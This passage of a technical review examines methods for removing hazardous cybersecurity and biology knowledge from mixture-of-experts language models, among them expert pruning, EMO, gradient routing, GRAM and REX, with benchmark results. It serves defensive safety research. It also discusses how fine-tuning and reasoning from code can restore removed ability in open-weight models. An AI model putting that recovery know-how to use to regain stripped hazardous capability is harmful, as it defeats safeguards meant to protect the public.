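In their WMDP experiments, Zhuang's and Xie's teams measured what the models had retained only with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that is a poor substitute for a coding test. When Jin and colleagues applied gradient difference, a standard unlearning method, to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, its WMDP-Cyber score fell from 57.6% to 36.9% and its MMLU score only from 82.4% to 78.6%, but its GSM8K mathematics score fell from 85.8% to zero. Coding ability could also collapse with only a small drop in MMLU.

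Xie and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the text on which the model should keep its performance, which makes damage to coding more likely. An expert that processes all kinds of code may be highly active on security text and nearly inactive on Wikipedia, so TRACE could treat it as an expert in hazardous knowledge. The extra weighting would then protect the expert's processing of Wikipedia articles but not of ordinary programs.

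Jin and colleagues come closest to describing the effect of deleting the experts used disproportionately for hazardous text. Before moving the hazardous knowledge into newly added experts, they identified the eight experts in each layer whose use on hazardous text most exceeded their use on educational web pages. They weakened these experts instead of switching them off because, they write, setting them to zero would severely damage general ability. The paper's main text gives no figures for this damage, but the claim suggests that these experts also contribute a lot to general ability.

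A short search found no study that deletes a model's naturally formed cybersecurity experts and then tests both hacking and coding. Such a study would need to select the experts by comparing security text with ordinary code, because a comparison with Wikipedia would also pick out general coding experts. It would need to test the pruned model on exploiting flaws and on ordinary software tasks of similar length, so that a general loss of reliability would show up in both. As a control, it would need to test the effect of deleting other experts that the router uses equally often on code.

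## Can training produce expert groups that work alone?

Most models discussed so far were not trained to keep subjects apart, and researchers who looked for one subject's experts often found that those experts also handled other subjects. Developers can change the training so that a group of experts learns everything its subject requires. Early versions of this approach relied on labeled text, but training EMO, a model from 2026, requires only information about where each document begins and ends.

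### One expert per labeled domain

In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) used domain labels instead of a router to assign tokens to experts during training. They sorted training text into eight domains by source, such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments, and gave each domain one expert per layer. Every token of a court opinion, for example, went to the legal expert in each layer.

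Each expert became the best at predicting its own domain. But in the largest version, the experts' average perplexity was 13.8, the same as an ordinary dense model's, and they did worse than the dense model on web pages, news and Reddit. Those domains overlap with others, so their experts probably did worse because they hadn't learned from related text. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that fixed domains are too rigid. Blending several experts, based on how well each domain fit the text so far, lowered average perplexity to 13.4.

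Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, trained copies of the dense model Llama-2 7B separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. The copy trained on code improved from 12.8% to 31.7% on HumanEval, but its score on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 29.9%. They then merged the three copies and the original into one MoE model and trained it on all the data together. This restored general knowledge, but the experts matched their original subjects less closely. The router hardly used the code expert without a load-balancing loss, and with one it used the code expert more than any other for both mathematics and code.

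*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) trains experts separately so that organizations can contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each data owner trains one expert alongside a frozen expert that learned from public text, while the rest of the model stays fixed. Because every new expert learns to work with the same public expert, the experts work together after merging.

A version with separately trained experts for public text, mathematics, educational text and code averaged 47.8% on a range of tests. A conventional MoE model trained on the same data with twice the computation averaged 51.5%, and one trained with equal computation on half the data averaged 46.3%. On coding tests, the version with separate experts scored 17.3%, while the conventional models scored 27.0% and 22.2% respectively.

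Freezing everything but the experts works less well in the later stages of training, when a model learns to follow instructions and reason. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) reports that freezing the other weights in these stages significantly degraded domain experts, and suggests that the attention weights also need to change.

Wang and colleagues object that labels are expensive and often ambiguous, and that with a fixed set of domains it is unclear which experts to use for a new subject. Labels also describe data rather than capabilities, and training on one domain can improve ability in another. In the FlexOlmo study, the original model scored 1.0% on coding tests. Further training on mathematics alone raised the score to 18.1%, while further training on code instead raised it to 22.4%. Deleting a "code expert" might therefore leave much of a model's coding ability in its mathematics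 expert.

Experts can learn to specialize by subject without labeled text. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes earlier work in which the router chose experts once for a whole passage. Those experts tended to specialize in subjects, whereas experts chosen token by token often specialized in syntax.

### One pool of experts per document

In EMO, which the research institute Ai2 released in May 2026, the router still selects experts for each token, but during training it must select them from a pool that it picks for the whole document. Wang and colleagues reasoned that the tokens of one document usually concern the same subject.

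For a document with T tokens, let pₜ(i) be the probability that the router assigns to expert i on token t. The pool D consists of the d experts with the highest average

(1/T) Σₜ pₜ(i)

For each token, the probabilities of experts outside the pool become zero, and the others are scaled up so that they add up to one:

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σⱼ pₜ(j)

where the sum covers the experts in D. The token goes to the k experts with the highest p̂, which also serve as routing weights.

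Suppose a layer has five experts, the router picks two per token, and a document of three tokens gets a pool of three.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Token 2 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Token 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

The pool is A, B and C. The first two tokens go to the same experts as they would without the pool. The third would have gone to D and B, but D is outside the pool. The third token's probabilities for A, B and C become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so it goes to B and C.

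Training then adjusts B and C to process that token. If it is a comma, B and C have to learn to handle commas in this kind of text, because the token can't be routed to an expert that handles commas for every subject. This is probably why the resulting groups can work alone.

A small pool makes a document's tokens share fewer experts, while a pool containing every expert gives an ordinary MoE model. A model trained with the pool size fixed at 32 worked best with about 32 experts and did worse with all its experts. The team therefore drew a new pool size at random for each document, from eight experts to all of them. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions each version answered correctly.

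| Experts kept per layer | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool size fixed at 32 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.6 |
| Random pool size | 33.7 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 38.1 |

### Balancing the load over many documents

The pool rule keeps each document within a few experts. This conflicts with the load-balancing loss when developers compute that loss over only a few documents at a time, because the loss then pushes the router to spread each document over all the experts.

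If a layer has 128 routed experts and a document uses a pool of 32 evenly, the penalty n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ computed on that document alone is 128 × 32 × (1/32 × 1/32) = 4. Four such documents whose pools don't overlap use all 128 experts evenly, so the penalty computed over all four is 128 × 128 × (1/128 × 1/128) = 1, its value for perfectly even use. When the penalty is computed over many documents, it therefore no longer discourages separate pools, and it encourages different documents to use different experts.

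Wang and colleagues did this by combining the expert counts from all the processors that train the model in parallel. Training was unstable when each processor used only its own counts.

Balancing over small batches may be one reason that experts in ordinary models mix unrelated features, but balancing over many documents doesn't seem to be enough to produce usable groups. The team apparently balanced its standard comparison model over many documents too, and that model's groups still failed when used alone.

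### How well do the groups work?

EMO has 14 billion parameters and uses one billion per token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and eight experts process each token. The team trained it on one trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a final phase. They also trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same text, but without the pool rule.

To make a smaller model for one subject, the researchers ranked each layer's experts by average routing probability on sample questions and kept the top ones. They did this separately for 16 subject areas in MMLU, for 13 in the harder MMLU-Pro, and for GSM8K. The table shows scores in percent.

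| Test | Standard model, all experts | EMO, all experts | EMO, 25% kept | EMO, 12.5% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | – | – |
| Five short-answer tests | 59.7 | 57.9 | – | – |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 41.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 16.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 13.9 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 12.2 |

With all its experts, EMO scores 0.8 to 1.9 points below the standard model on four of the five rows, but it loses much less when most of the experts are removed. With a quarter of the experts kept, EMO lost about one point and the standard model about ten. With an eighth kept, EMO lost about three points and the standard model about 15. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so a 15-point loss leaves the standard model little better than chance.

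The models' answers to one GSM8K problem also show the difference. In the problem, Harry slept nine hours and James slept two-thirds as long, and the task is to find how much longer Harry slept. With eight experts per layer, the standard model wrote "2005" over and over, while EMO correctly answered three hours.

A single sample question, shown with several solved examples, was enough to choose a subset of experts about as good as one chosen from the full sample. Choosing experts by EASY-EP instead of routing probability made little difference for EMO.

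In a smaller run on 130 billion tokens, a subset of EMO with 32 experts per layer did at least as well as a 32-expert model the team trained from scratch, except in MMLU's miscellaneous category. The team leaves this category out of its averages because it isn't a single subject. The subset's weaker result there suggests that a small group of experts is less useful for questions that span many subjects.

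Developers may be able to get some of these benefits without training a new model from scratch. When the team applied the pool rule only during the last 50 billion tokens of training, keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered the model's MMLU score from 42.3% to 38.8%. This loss is bigger than EMO's but much smaller than the standard model's.

None of these tests involves writing a program. The closest are multiple-choice questions on computer science, so it is still unknown whether a small group of EMO's experts can code.

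### What do the groups correspond to?

To see what EMO had learned, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. They had an AI model, Claude Code, describe the clusters. The standard model's clusters corresponded to kinds of words, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's corresponded to subjects, such as health, US politics, news reporting, and reviews of films and music.

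In EMO, most tokens from the same document fell into the same cluster. The pool rule makes this likely, because it trains the router to treat a document's tokens alike. Different documents about health also ended up in the same cluster, which is more informative because nothing in the training marked them as related.

The team also compared average expert use across 24 human-labeled kinds of web page, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of use are proportional. Most pairs scored above 0.6 in the standard model, while in EMO they typically scored below 0.4, especially in later layers. Related kinds of page still had more similar expert use than unrelated ones. EMO therefore separates the kinds of page much more than the standard model does, but they still share experts.

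### Why did the standard model fail when coding models survive?

The standard model's collapse seems to conflict with Jha's finding that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B codes about as well with half its experts, but the two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Standard model in the EMO study | Qwen model pruned for code |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 14 billion | 35 billion |
| Experts kept per layer | 32 or 16 of 128 | 128 of 256 |
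| Tests | Exam questions and school mathematics | Short Python programs |
| Score before pruning | 42% on MMLU, 14% on GSM8K | 89% on HumanEval+ |
| How experts were ranked | Average routing probability | REAP |
| Text used for ranking | Questions on the tested subject | 70% coding, 30% general |

The share of experts kept explains part of the conflict, since the coding models also got clearly worse with only a quarter of theirs. But the standard model was already failing with half its experts. Its GSM8K score fell from 13.9% to 4.9%, according to The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance*.

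The ranking method matters too. Ranking experts by average routing probability resembles ranking them by total routing weight, which worked far worse than REAP on the Qwen model when few experts were left. Wang and colleagues also tried EASY-EP on their standard model, but not REAP. EASY-EP helped when many experts remained, but the model still failed with few.

Factual exams may also require more experts than programming does, as Lasby and colleagues' pruning results suggest. But this can't explain the drop in scores on GSM8K, which requires little factual knowledge.

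Another possible explanation is that the standard model had less spare capacity. It solved only one in seven GSM8K problems when intact, so slight damage could have spoiled many of its correct answers. The Qwen model is larger and far more capable, so the same damage would probably affect it less.

Jha proposes that deleting whole experts ruins a general model tested on many subjects, but does little harm when the calibration text and the tests both match one subject. In the EMO study, the standard model still broke even though the team chose experts separately for each subject, so matching isn't always enough. The general text in Jha's calibration mix may have helped by protecting experts that every subject needs.

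No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. Wang and colleagues have released both their models, so other researchers could prune the standard one with REAP, or test EMO's subsets on code if the full model can program well enough.

### Would deleting a group remove its subject?

EMO's results show that small groups of experts are enough to handle a subject. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether deleting a group would remove the model's ability in that subject. As a future use, they suggest switching off groups associated with gambling or adult content in apps for children, or restricting access to biomedical knowledge. Their released evaluation scripts keep the best experts for a task and test that task, but none deletes those experts and tests what remains.

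Deleting a subject's top 32 experts may not remove all of the model's ability in that subject, partly because the pool size is random. Pool sizes range from eight to 127 and average about 68, so a typical training document could use about half of a layer's experts. Experts outside the top 32 will therefore have learned from the subject's documents too, and might compensate if the top 32 were deleted. Deletion could also harm other subjects, because some of the top 32 may be important to them.

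Researchers tested deleting experts in two of the earlier models with labeled domains. In a small DEMix model, removing a domain's expert raised perplexity on that domain from 18.2 to 28.5 on average, close to the 30.6 of a model that had never seen the domain. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model forgets the domain, because the attention layers were also trained on every domain. FlexOlmo avoids that problem by freezing those layers. When Shi and colleagues removed FlexOlmo's news expert, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well as before on other tests. They don't report removing the code expert.

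In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) ran the kind of test that EMO still needs, but on a conventionally trained model, Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer. For each of several subjects and languages, they blocked the 16 experts that the model used most disproportionately for it, then measured how much the loss rose on text in that subject or language and on other text. They called a group of experts selective if blocking it raised the loss on its own subject or language more than blocking 16 random experts did, and raised the loss on any related one by at most a third as much.

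| Experts blocked | Rise in loss on their own text | Largest rise on related text |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.37 (English) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |

Only the Arabic group clearly passed once the team allowed for statistical uncertainty. Blocking it multiplied perplexity on Arabic text by about six. The code group narrowly failed, and blocking it did not lower the model's score on 60 HumanEval problems. The mathematics group looked selective by this measure, but blocking it also lowered scores on a general reasoning exam.

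These results may understate how separable the subjects are. The team seems to have blocked the same 16 expert numbers in every layer, although experts with the same number don't correspond across layers. Selecting experts separately in each layer, as Wang and colleagues did when choosing which to keep, would test EMO more fairly. Jin and colleagues pursued separability more directly by training hazardous knowledge into experts that they intended to delete.

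## Can hazardous knowledge be trained into parts that are later removed?

EMO's expert groups form without labels, but a developer who knows in advance which subject to remove can reserve some parameters, let only those parameters learn from text on that subject, and delete them after training. Moonshot filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which produced only a model without the filtered material. Reserving parameters could produce two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else.

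### Deciding which parameters learn

After each batch of text, training moves every parameter θ a little in the direction that would have improved the model's predictions. If L is the loss and η sets the size of the step, the simplest version of this update is

θ ← θ − η m (∂L/∂θ)

In ordinary training, m is always 1. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed choosing m separately for different pieces of text and different parts of the model. Where m is 0, the model still uses the parameter to make predictions, but training on that text doesn't change it. Despite its name, gradient routing doesn't require an MoE router.

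The team first tried gradient routing on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. They added neurons to some layers, directed learning from those stories into the new neurons, deleted the neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories. When they labeled every forest story, a model that had never seen those stories was harder to retrain on them than the gradient-routed model. When they left some forest stories unlabeled, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering out the labeled stories did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

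Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. The labeled stories create useful features in the reserved neurons. Those neurons also help predict similar unlabeled stories, which leaves less error to drive the rest of the model to learn the same features. In another experiment, they routed only the token "California" to one entry of the model's vectors. That entry also became associated with "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Los", which they had not routed there.

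A larger test shows that deletion can also do a lot of damage to a model's handling of ordinary text. The team directed learning from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The damage mainly affected biology text only after some fine-tuning on web text. After retraining on two biology examples, the loss on biology text was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text.

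### Removing Spanish and biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, called selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. The earlier method blocked the learning signal at the outputs of neurons, which also changed what earlier layers learned and left some paths unblocked. The new method computes all the updates normally, then discards those that aren't allowed for that text. It treats three kinds of text differently.

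| Text | Parameters used to predict it | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the subject to remove | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labeled as other text | All but the reserved ones | All but the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

The second row prepares the model for the deletion, because it has to handle some ordinary text without the reserved parameters.

The first experiment used stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. The part reserved for Spanish was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. To measure how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model, the team left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the team deleted the reserved part, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabeled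 amount. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are tiny.

The second experiment removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled the articles, so some outside the biology category still contained biology. The table shows what percentage of its full training computation an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally well.

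| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology articles | 5 | 93 | 110 |
| Filtering out the related subjects too | 4 | 33 | 115 |
| Selective gradient masking | 1 | 62 | 95 |

Shilov and colleagues removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter did, and kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they were trained on additional general text, using the computation that filtering saved.

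However, the reserved parameters had never held much biology. Even before the deletion, the complete model predicted biology text only as well as an ordinary model with 15% of the computation. Much of the biology missing after the deletion had never been learned properly, so this version would be of little use to a trusted biologist. When the team loosened the restrictions and reserved more neurons, the model's performance matched that of an ordinary model with 70% of the computation before the deletion and 12% after it. This better demonstrates that knowledge can be stored in removable parts, but the deletion also leaves more biology behind.

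Shilov and colleagues also fine-tuned the reduced models on a mixture of biology and other text to see how quickly they relearned biology. The model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles internal vectors, needed 13 million biology tokens to match an ordinary model. The model trained with selective gradient masking needed 92 million, the same as the one trained on strictly filtered data.

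### One model with four removable modules

These experiments each removed one subject. In July 2026, researchers at the company AE Studio and at Anthropic published GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, which gives several subjects their own removable parts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject, next to a large feed-forward network that processes all text. For an input x, these parts together output

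y = C(x) + Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where C is the large network, Eᵢ is the module for subject i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Labels decide which modules are on during training, and the developer decides afterwards. Since GRAM has no learned router and doesn't choose experts for each token, it isn't an MoE model. Its results show what separate parameters can do, but not whether a router would send hazardous text to the right ones.

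The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens of text, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text, which included code in other programming languages. The cybersecurity text consisted of research papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. A model that predicts such papers badly has lost some academic knowledge, but it could still exploit a flaw in a program.

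To measure performance, Roland and colleagues compare each model with an ordinary model trained on everything. If s(ℓ) is the number of training steps the ordinary model needed to reach a loss of ℓ on some subject, then

compute ratio = s(loss of the tested model) / s(final loss of the ordinary model)

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps, and the tested model's final loss equals the ordinary model's loss after 6,000 steps. The compute ratio is then 0.6. The ratio should be close to 1 for subjects the developer keeps and as low as possible for those it removes.

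The clearest figures come from the team's small-scale test with children's stories on four special topics. The team fine-tuned the reduced models on 128 stories from each removed topic.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models trained on filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
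| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's ratio of 0.77 on removed topics nearly matches the 0.78 that filtered models reached on topics they had never seen. Both ratios are high because most of what helps to predict a story about aliens also appears in other stories. A version with DEMix layers, which have no large shared network, reached only 0.25 on general stories, because each expert had to learn basic language from its own share of the text.

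At 800 million parameters, GRAM again closely matched filtering on general text and on both kept and removed subjects. It needed one training run, while filtering needed one for each of the five combinations of subjects tested. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens per removed subject recovered little of the removed ability after GRAM or filtering, but reversed most of the effect of unlearning. The team describes this as a limited attack and expects more data to bring back some of the ability even in filtered models.

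In the 800-million-parameter experiment, the general parameters also learned from roughly half the batches of sensitive text, although Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains the method as freezing them while a module learns. The story experiments showed a trade-off in this setting. When the general parameters learned from every such batch instead of none, the compute ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04 for kept topics, but also from 0.69 to 0.89 for removed topics.

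The team then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, GRAM behaved much like filtering. The compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew, probably because general language skills account for more of a small model's performance on a specialist subject. But Roland and colleagues note that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on the subject it kept was unexpectedly high, which the team attributes to a change in how they combined updates from different batches. They ran each of the two largest sizes only once.

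### What if some hazardous text has no label?

Hazardous material is hard to label completely. Shilov and colleagues point out that one classifier catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, so filtering with it removes more than 8% of the training data. A less aggressive classifier would discard less of the useful text but miss more of the hazardous text.

Roland and colleagues tested this by removing the labels from half of the training text of a 400-million-parameter model. On unlabeled text, GRAM switched on all its modules and let every parameter learn, while filtering treated the text as general. The compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering, and the ratios for general text were 0.96 and 0.99. GRAM therefore removed much more hazardous knowledge but did slightly worse on general text. The team suspects that absorption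 explains this result but has not tested this directly.

The labels were missing at random, which makes the test easier than the real problem. A classifier tends to miss certain kinds of text consistently, such as a discussion of a security flaw inside an ordinary bug report. If the labeled examples contain nothing similar, the cybersecurity module may not learn to recognize such text, and the general parameters will learn from it instead. Roland and colleagues list such systematic errors as an open question.

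### Moving knowledge into new experts

All these methods require training a model from scratch, and their experiments used models without routed experts. *Expanding proven isolation techniques to high-risk capability domains*, a funding proposal on Manifund by Krishna Patel, describes gradient routing in an MoE model. After she deleted the medical experts from a model with 1.2 billion parameters, it predicted medical text only as well as a model trained with 250,000 times less computation. The factor was 62,500 after a correction to the model's output probabilities. The loss on other text rose by less than 0.02. These effects are large, but the proposal was written to raise money and gives few details of the experiments.

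In October 2026, Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory published REX, which instead starts from a finished MoE model. They applied it to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, separately for biology and cybersecurity.

REX first selects the eight experts in each layer whose use on hazardous text most exceeds their use on general text. An expert chosen for 12% of hazardous tokens and 2% of general ones, a difference of 10 points, therefore ranks above one chosen for 30% and 28%, a difference of 2. REX then adds copies of the selected experts to the model and multiplies the originals by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7 so that they compete less with the copies.

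The next stage trains the experts and the router on both hazardous and general text. Both kinds of text update the router, but among the experts, hazardous text updates only the new ones and general text updates only the original ones. The model also has to process general text without using the new experts.

Two extra penalties teach the router to separate them. Let z be the average share of routing weight that goes to the new experts. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the first penalty is

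6 × max(0, 0.75 − z) on hazardous text, and max(0, z − 0.02) on general text

so it disappears once the new experts receive at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text. The second penalty applies only to general text. If h is the highest router score of any new expert, and s is the lowest score that would still get an original expert chosen, it is proportional to

max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

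This pushes every new expert clearly below the cut-off. Without it, a new expert could receive little total weight but still be among the eight chosen experts.

After this training, the team deletes the new experts and their rows in the router. It then uses RMU to clean up hazardous knowledge in the remaining experts of three early layers. The developer can keep the deleted experts and put them back into the cleaned model for trusted users.

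In the cybersecurity version of Qwen3.5, the cleaned model with the new experts attached scored 46.5% on WMDP-Cyber and 81.4% on MMLU. Without them, it scored 28.2% and 80.7%. Guessing scores 25% on WMDP-Cyber, so detaching the experts seems to have removed nearly all of the cybersecurity knowledge it tests, with almost no loss on MMLU. Detaching the new experts lowered WMDP-Cyber from 52.8% to 26.3% in Intern-S2 and from 38.9% to 29.4% in Gemma 4. MMLU fell by less than a percentage point in both.

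### How much knowledge did the new experts hold?

The separate stages give a less impressive picture. The table shows WMDP-Cyber scores in percent.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 58.9 | 50.8 |
| After training, with the new experts | 57.6 | 57.9 | 49.6 |
| New experts deleted | 43.2 | 45.1 | 48.1 |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 28.2 | 26.3 | 29.4 |
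| Cleanup of the original model, without new experts | 31.8 | 30.9 | 30.9 |

Deleting the new experts left Qwen3.5 with 56% of its advantage over guessing, and Gemma 4 with 94%. The cleanup caused much of the further reduction. When the team applied it to the original models, without adding or deleting any experts, the scores came within five points of those from the complete method.

The pattern is the same for biology. In Intern-S2, deletion before the cleanup lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy only from 79.4% to 64.3%, so the model kept 72% of its advantage over guessing. The model must have either kept most of the knowledge in the original experts, attention or other shared parts, or had another way to reach the answers.

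Jin and colleagues argue that the new experts store the hazardous knowledge, because putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raises WMDP-Bio by 48.4 points, from 32.4% to 80.8%. But before the cleanup, deleting the same experts had lowered the score by only 18.9 points, from 81.8% to 62.9%. The cleanup didn't change the new experts, so they can't have gained knowledge that would explain the 30-point difference. A more likely explanation is that they let hazardous text bypass the experts that the cleanup scrambled, and the model can then use knowledge stored elsewhere.

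In all three cybersecurity runs, the new experts learned nothing during this stage because the team set their learning rate to zero. They remained slightly noisy copies of the original experts. Only the router and the original experts changed. The team first weakened the original experts, then trained them only on general text. On hazardous text, the share of routing weight going to the new experts rose from 15–22% to 35–47%, so the original experts still received more than half.

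The team checked that the effect depends on which experts it deletes. It removed eight random original experts from every layer of Intern-S2's biology version instead of the eight new ones, and repeated this five times. The WMDP-Bio score averaged 78.9%, almost the same as before any were deleted, compared with 64.3% after removing the new experts. MMLU was about 82% in both cases. The number of deleted experts therefore doesn't explain the drop, but how heavily they are used still could, because the new experts process a large share of hazardous text and random ones process very little. Deleting original experts that are equally active on that text would be a stricter control, and the team ran no such test for cybersecurity.

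Another experiment compared four versions of REX to test which of its parts matter, again for biology in Intern-S2 and before the cleanup. In all four, hazardous text can't change the original experts.

| Version | With new experts | New experts deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 79.4 | 64.3 | 15.1 |
| New experts may process general text during training | 80.7 | 65.9 | 14.8 |
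| No routing penalties | 84.0 | 70.2 | 13.8 |
| Neither addition | 84.2 | 68.4 | 15.8 |

The complete method has the lowest score after deletion, but deletion lowers the score by about the same amount in every version. The two additions together mainly lowered the score before deletion, so they seem to have made the original experts forget knowledge rather than moved more of it into the new experts.

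### Does the knowledge return after fine-tuning?

REX has a clearer advantage when training continues. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned different versions on the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. The table shows their scores on the hazardous knowledge tests afterward.

| Version | Qwen3.5, cyber | Intern-S2, cyber | Gemma 4, cyber | Qwen3.5, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup only, then fine-tuning | 43.5 | 44.7 | 37.6 | 78.8 |
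| New experts deleted, cleanup, then fine-tuning | 35.9 | 35.9 | 35.7 | 63.0 |
| Cleaned model fine-tuned with new experts attached, then deletion | 27.3 | 29.8 | 34.0 | 42.8 |

The last row shows the complete REX procedure, which scored lower than all the usable unlearning methods in the comparison. This is probably because hazardous knowledge that returns during fine-tuning collects partly in the new experts, which the developer then deletes. This result is better evidence for removable storage than the deletion before the cleanup.

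But only the developer can follow this procedure. Someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have the deleted experts and can only fine-tune what is left, which resembles the second row more than the third. In Qwen3.5, that kind of fine-tuning raised the WMDP-Bio score from 32.4% to 63.0% and the cybersecurity score from 28.2% to 35.9%. The fine-tuning text was not hazardous, and for biology the team had also removed the life-science material. Shilov's and Roland's teams retrained their models on the removed subjects, but Jin and colleagues report no comparable attack on REX.

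### Did anyone check the models' coding?

Jin and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, two tests of everyday reasoning and school science, GSM8K mathematics problems and a test of following instructions, but they did not include a programming test.

The MMLU breakdown gives some reason for concern. After deletion and cleanup for cybersecurity, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.5% on the four computer-science subjects, but only from 82.5% to 81.4% on all other subjects. The overall score barely reflects this drop because computer science makes up just 3% of the questions. On the same four subjects, Intern-S2 lost 15 points and Gemma 4 lost 22. Fine-tuning recovered some of the loss, raising Qwen3.5 to 65.3%.

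Some of this loss is intended if one of the four subjects is computer security, as seems likely. But if Qwen3.5's score had dropped from 82% to the level of random guessing on that subject alone, the average for the four would have fallen by about 14 points, not 23. Qwen3.5 therefore probably lost other computer-science knowledge too.

The choice of general text may have contributed. The team compared security text with educational web pages instead of ordinary programs, so REX may have selected general coding experts. It would then have copied those experts, weakened the originals, and used web pages, which contain little code, to train the model to work without the copies. TRACE may also have selected general coding experts, because it compared security text with Wikipedia.

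Gemma 4's GSM8K score also fell from 71.4% to 53.6% after deletion and cleanup for cybersecurity, though fine-tuning brought it back to 69.9%. Writing long programs and fixing bugs might be at least as sensitive to this process.

GRAM doesn't settle the question either. About 15% of its general text was code, and performance on the whole mixture stayed high. But Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could write working programs. The Lisp module is a narrow example of separating one kind of code from the rest, but a programming language has its own vocabulary and syntax, while an attack on a Python program uses the same language as a repair.

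### Could a model work out what it has lost?

Removing knowledge from a model's parameters doesn't stop a user from supplying it in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge this and expect their method to be as vulnerable as filtering. They present the method as one of several layers of protection.

On the forum LessWrong, where Roland and colleagues had posted their work, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful, given that future models may learn continually or derive missing knowledge for themselves. One reply was that a model without virology knowledge would first have to take in a huge amount of text on the subject, which requires computation and gives the developer a chance to notice. This works for models that run on the developer's own servers, but nobody monitors a copy of an open-weight model on a private computer, so the only protection left in that case is the extra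 effort.

That effort may be smaller for hacking than for virology, because a model can often work out a missing fact about a program from its code but can't run a laboratory experiment on a virus. The reduced model would still have the coding skills needed to do this, because the removal is meant to preserve them.

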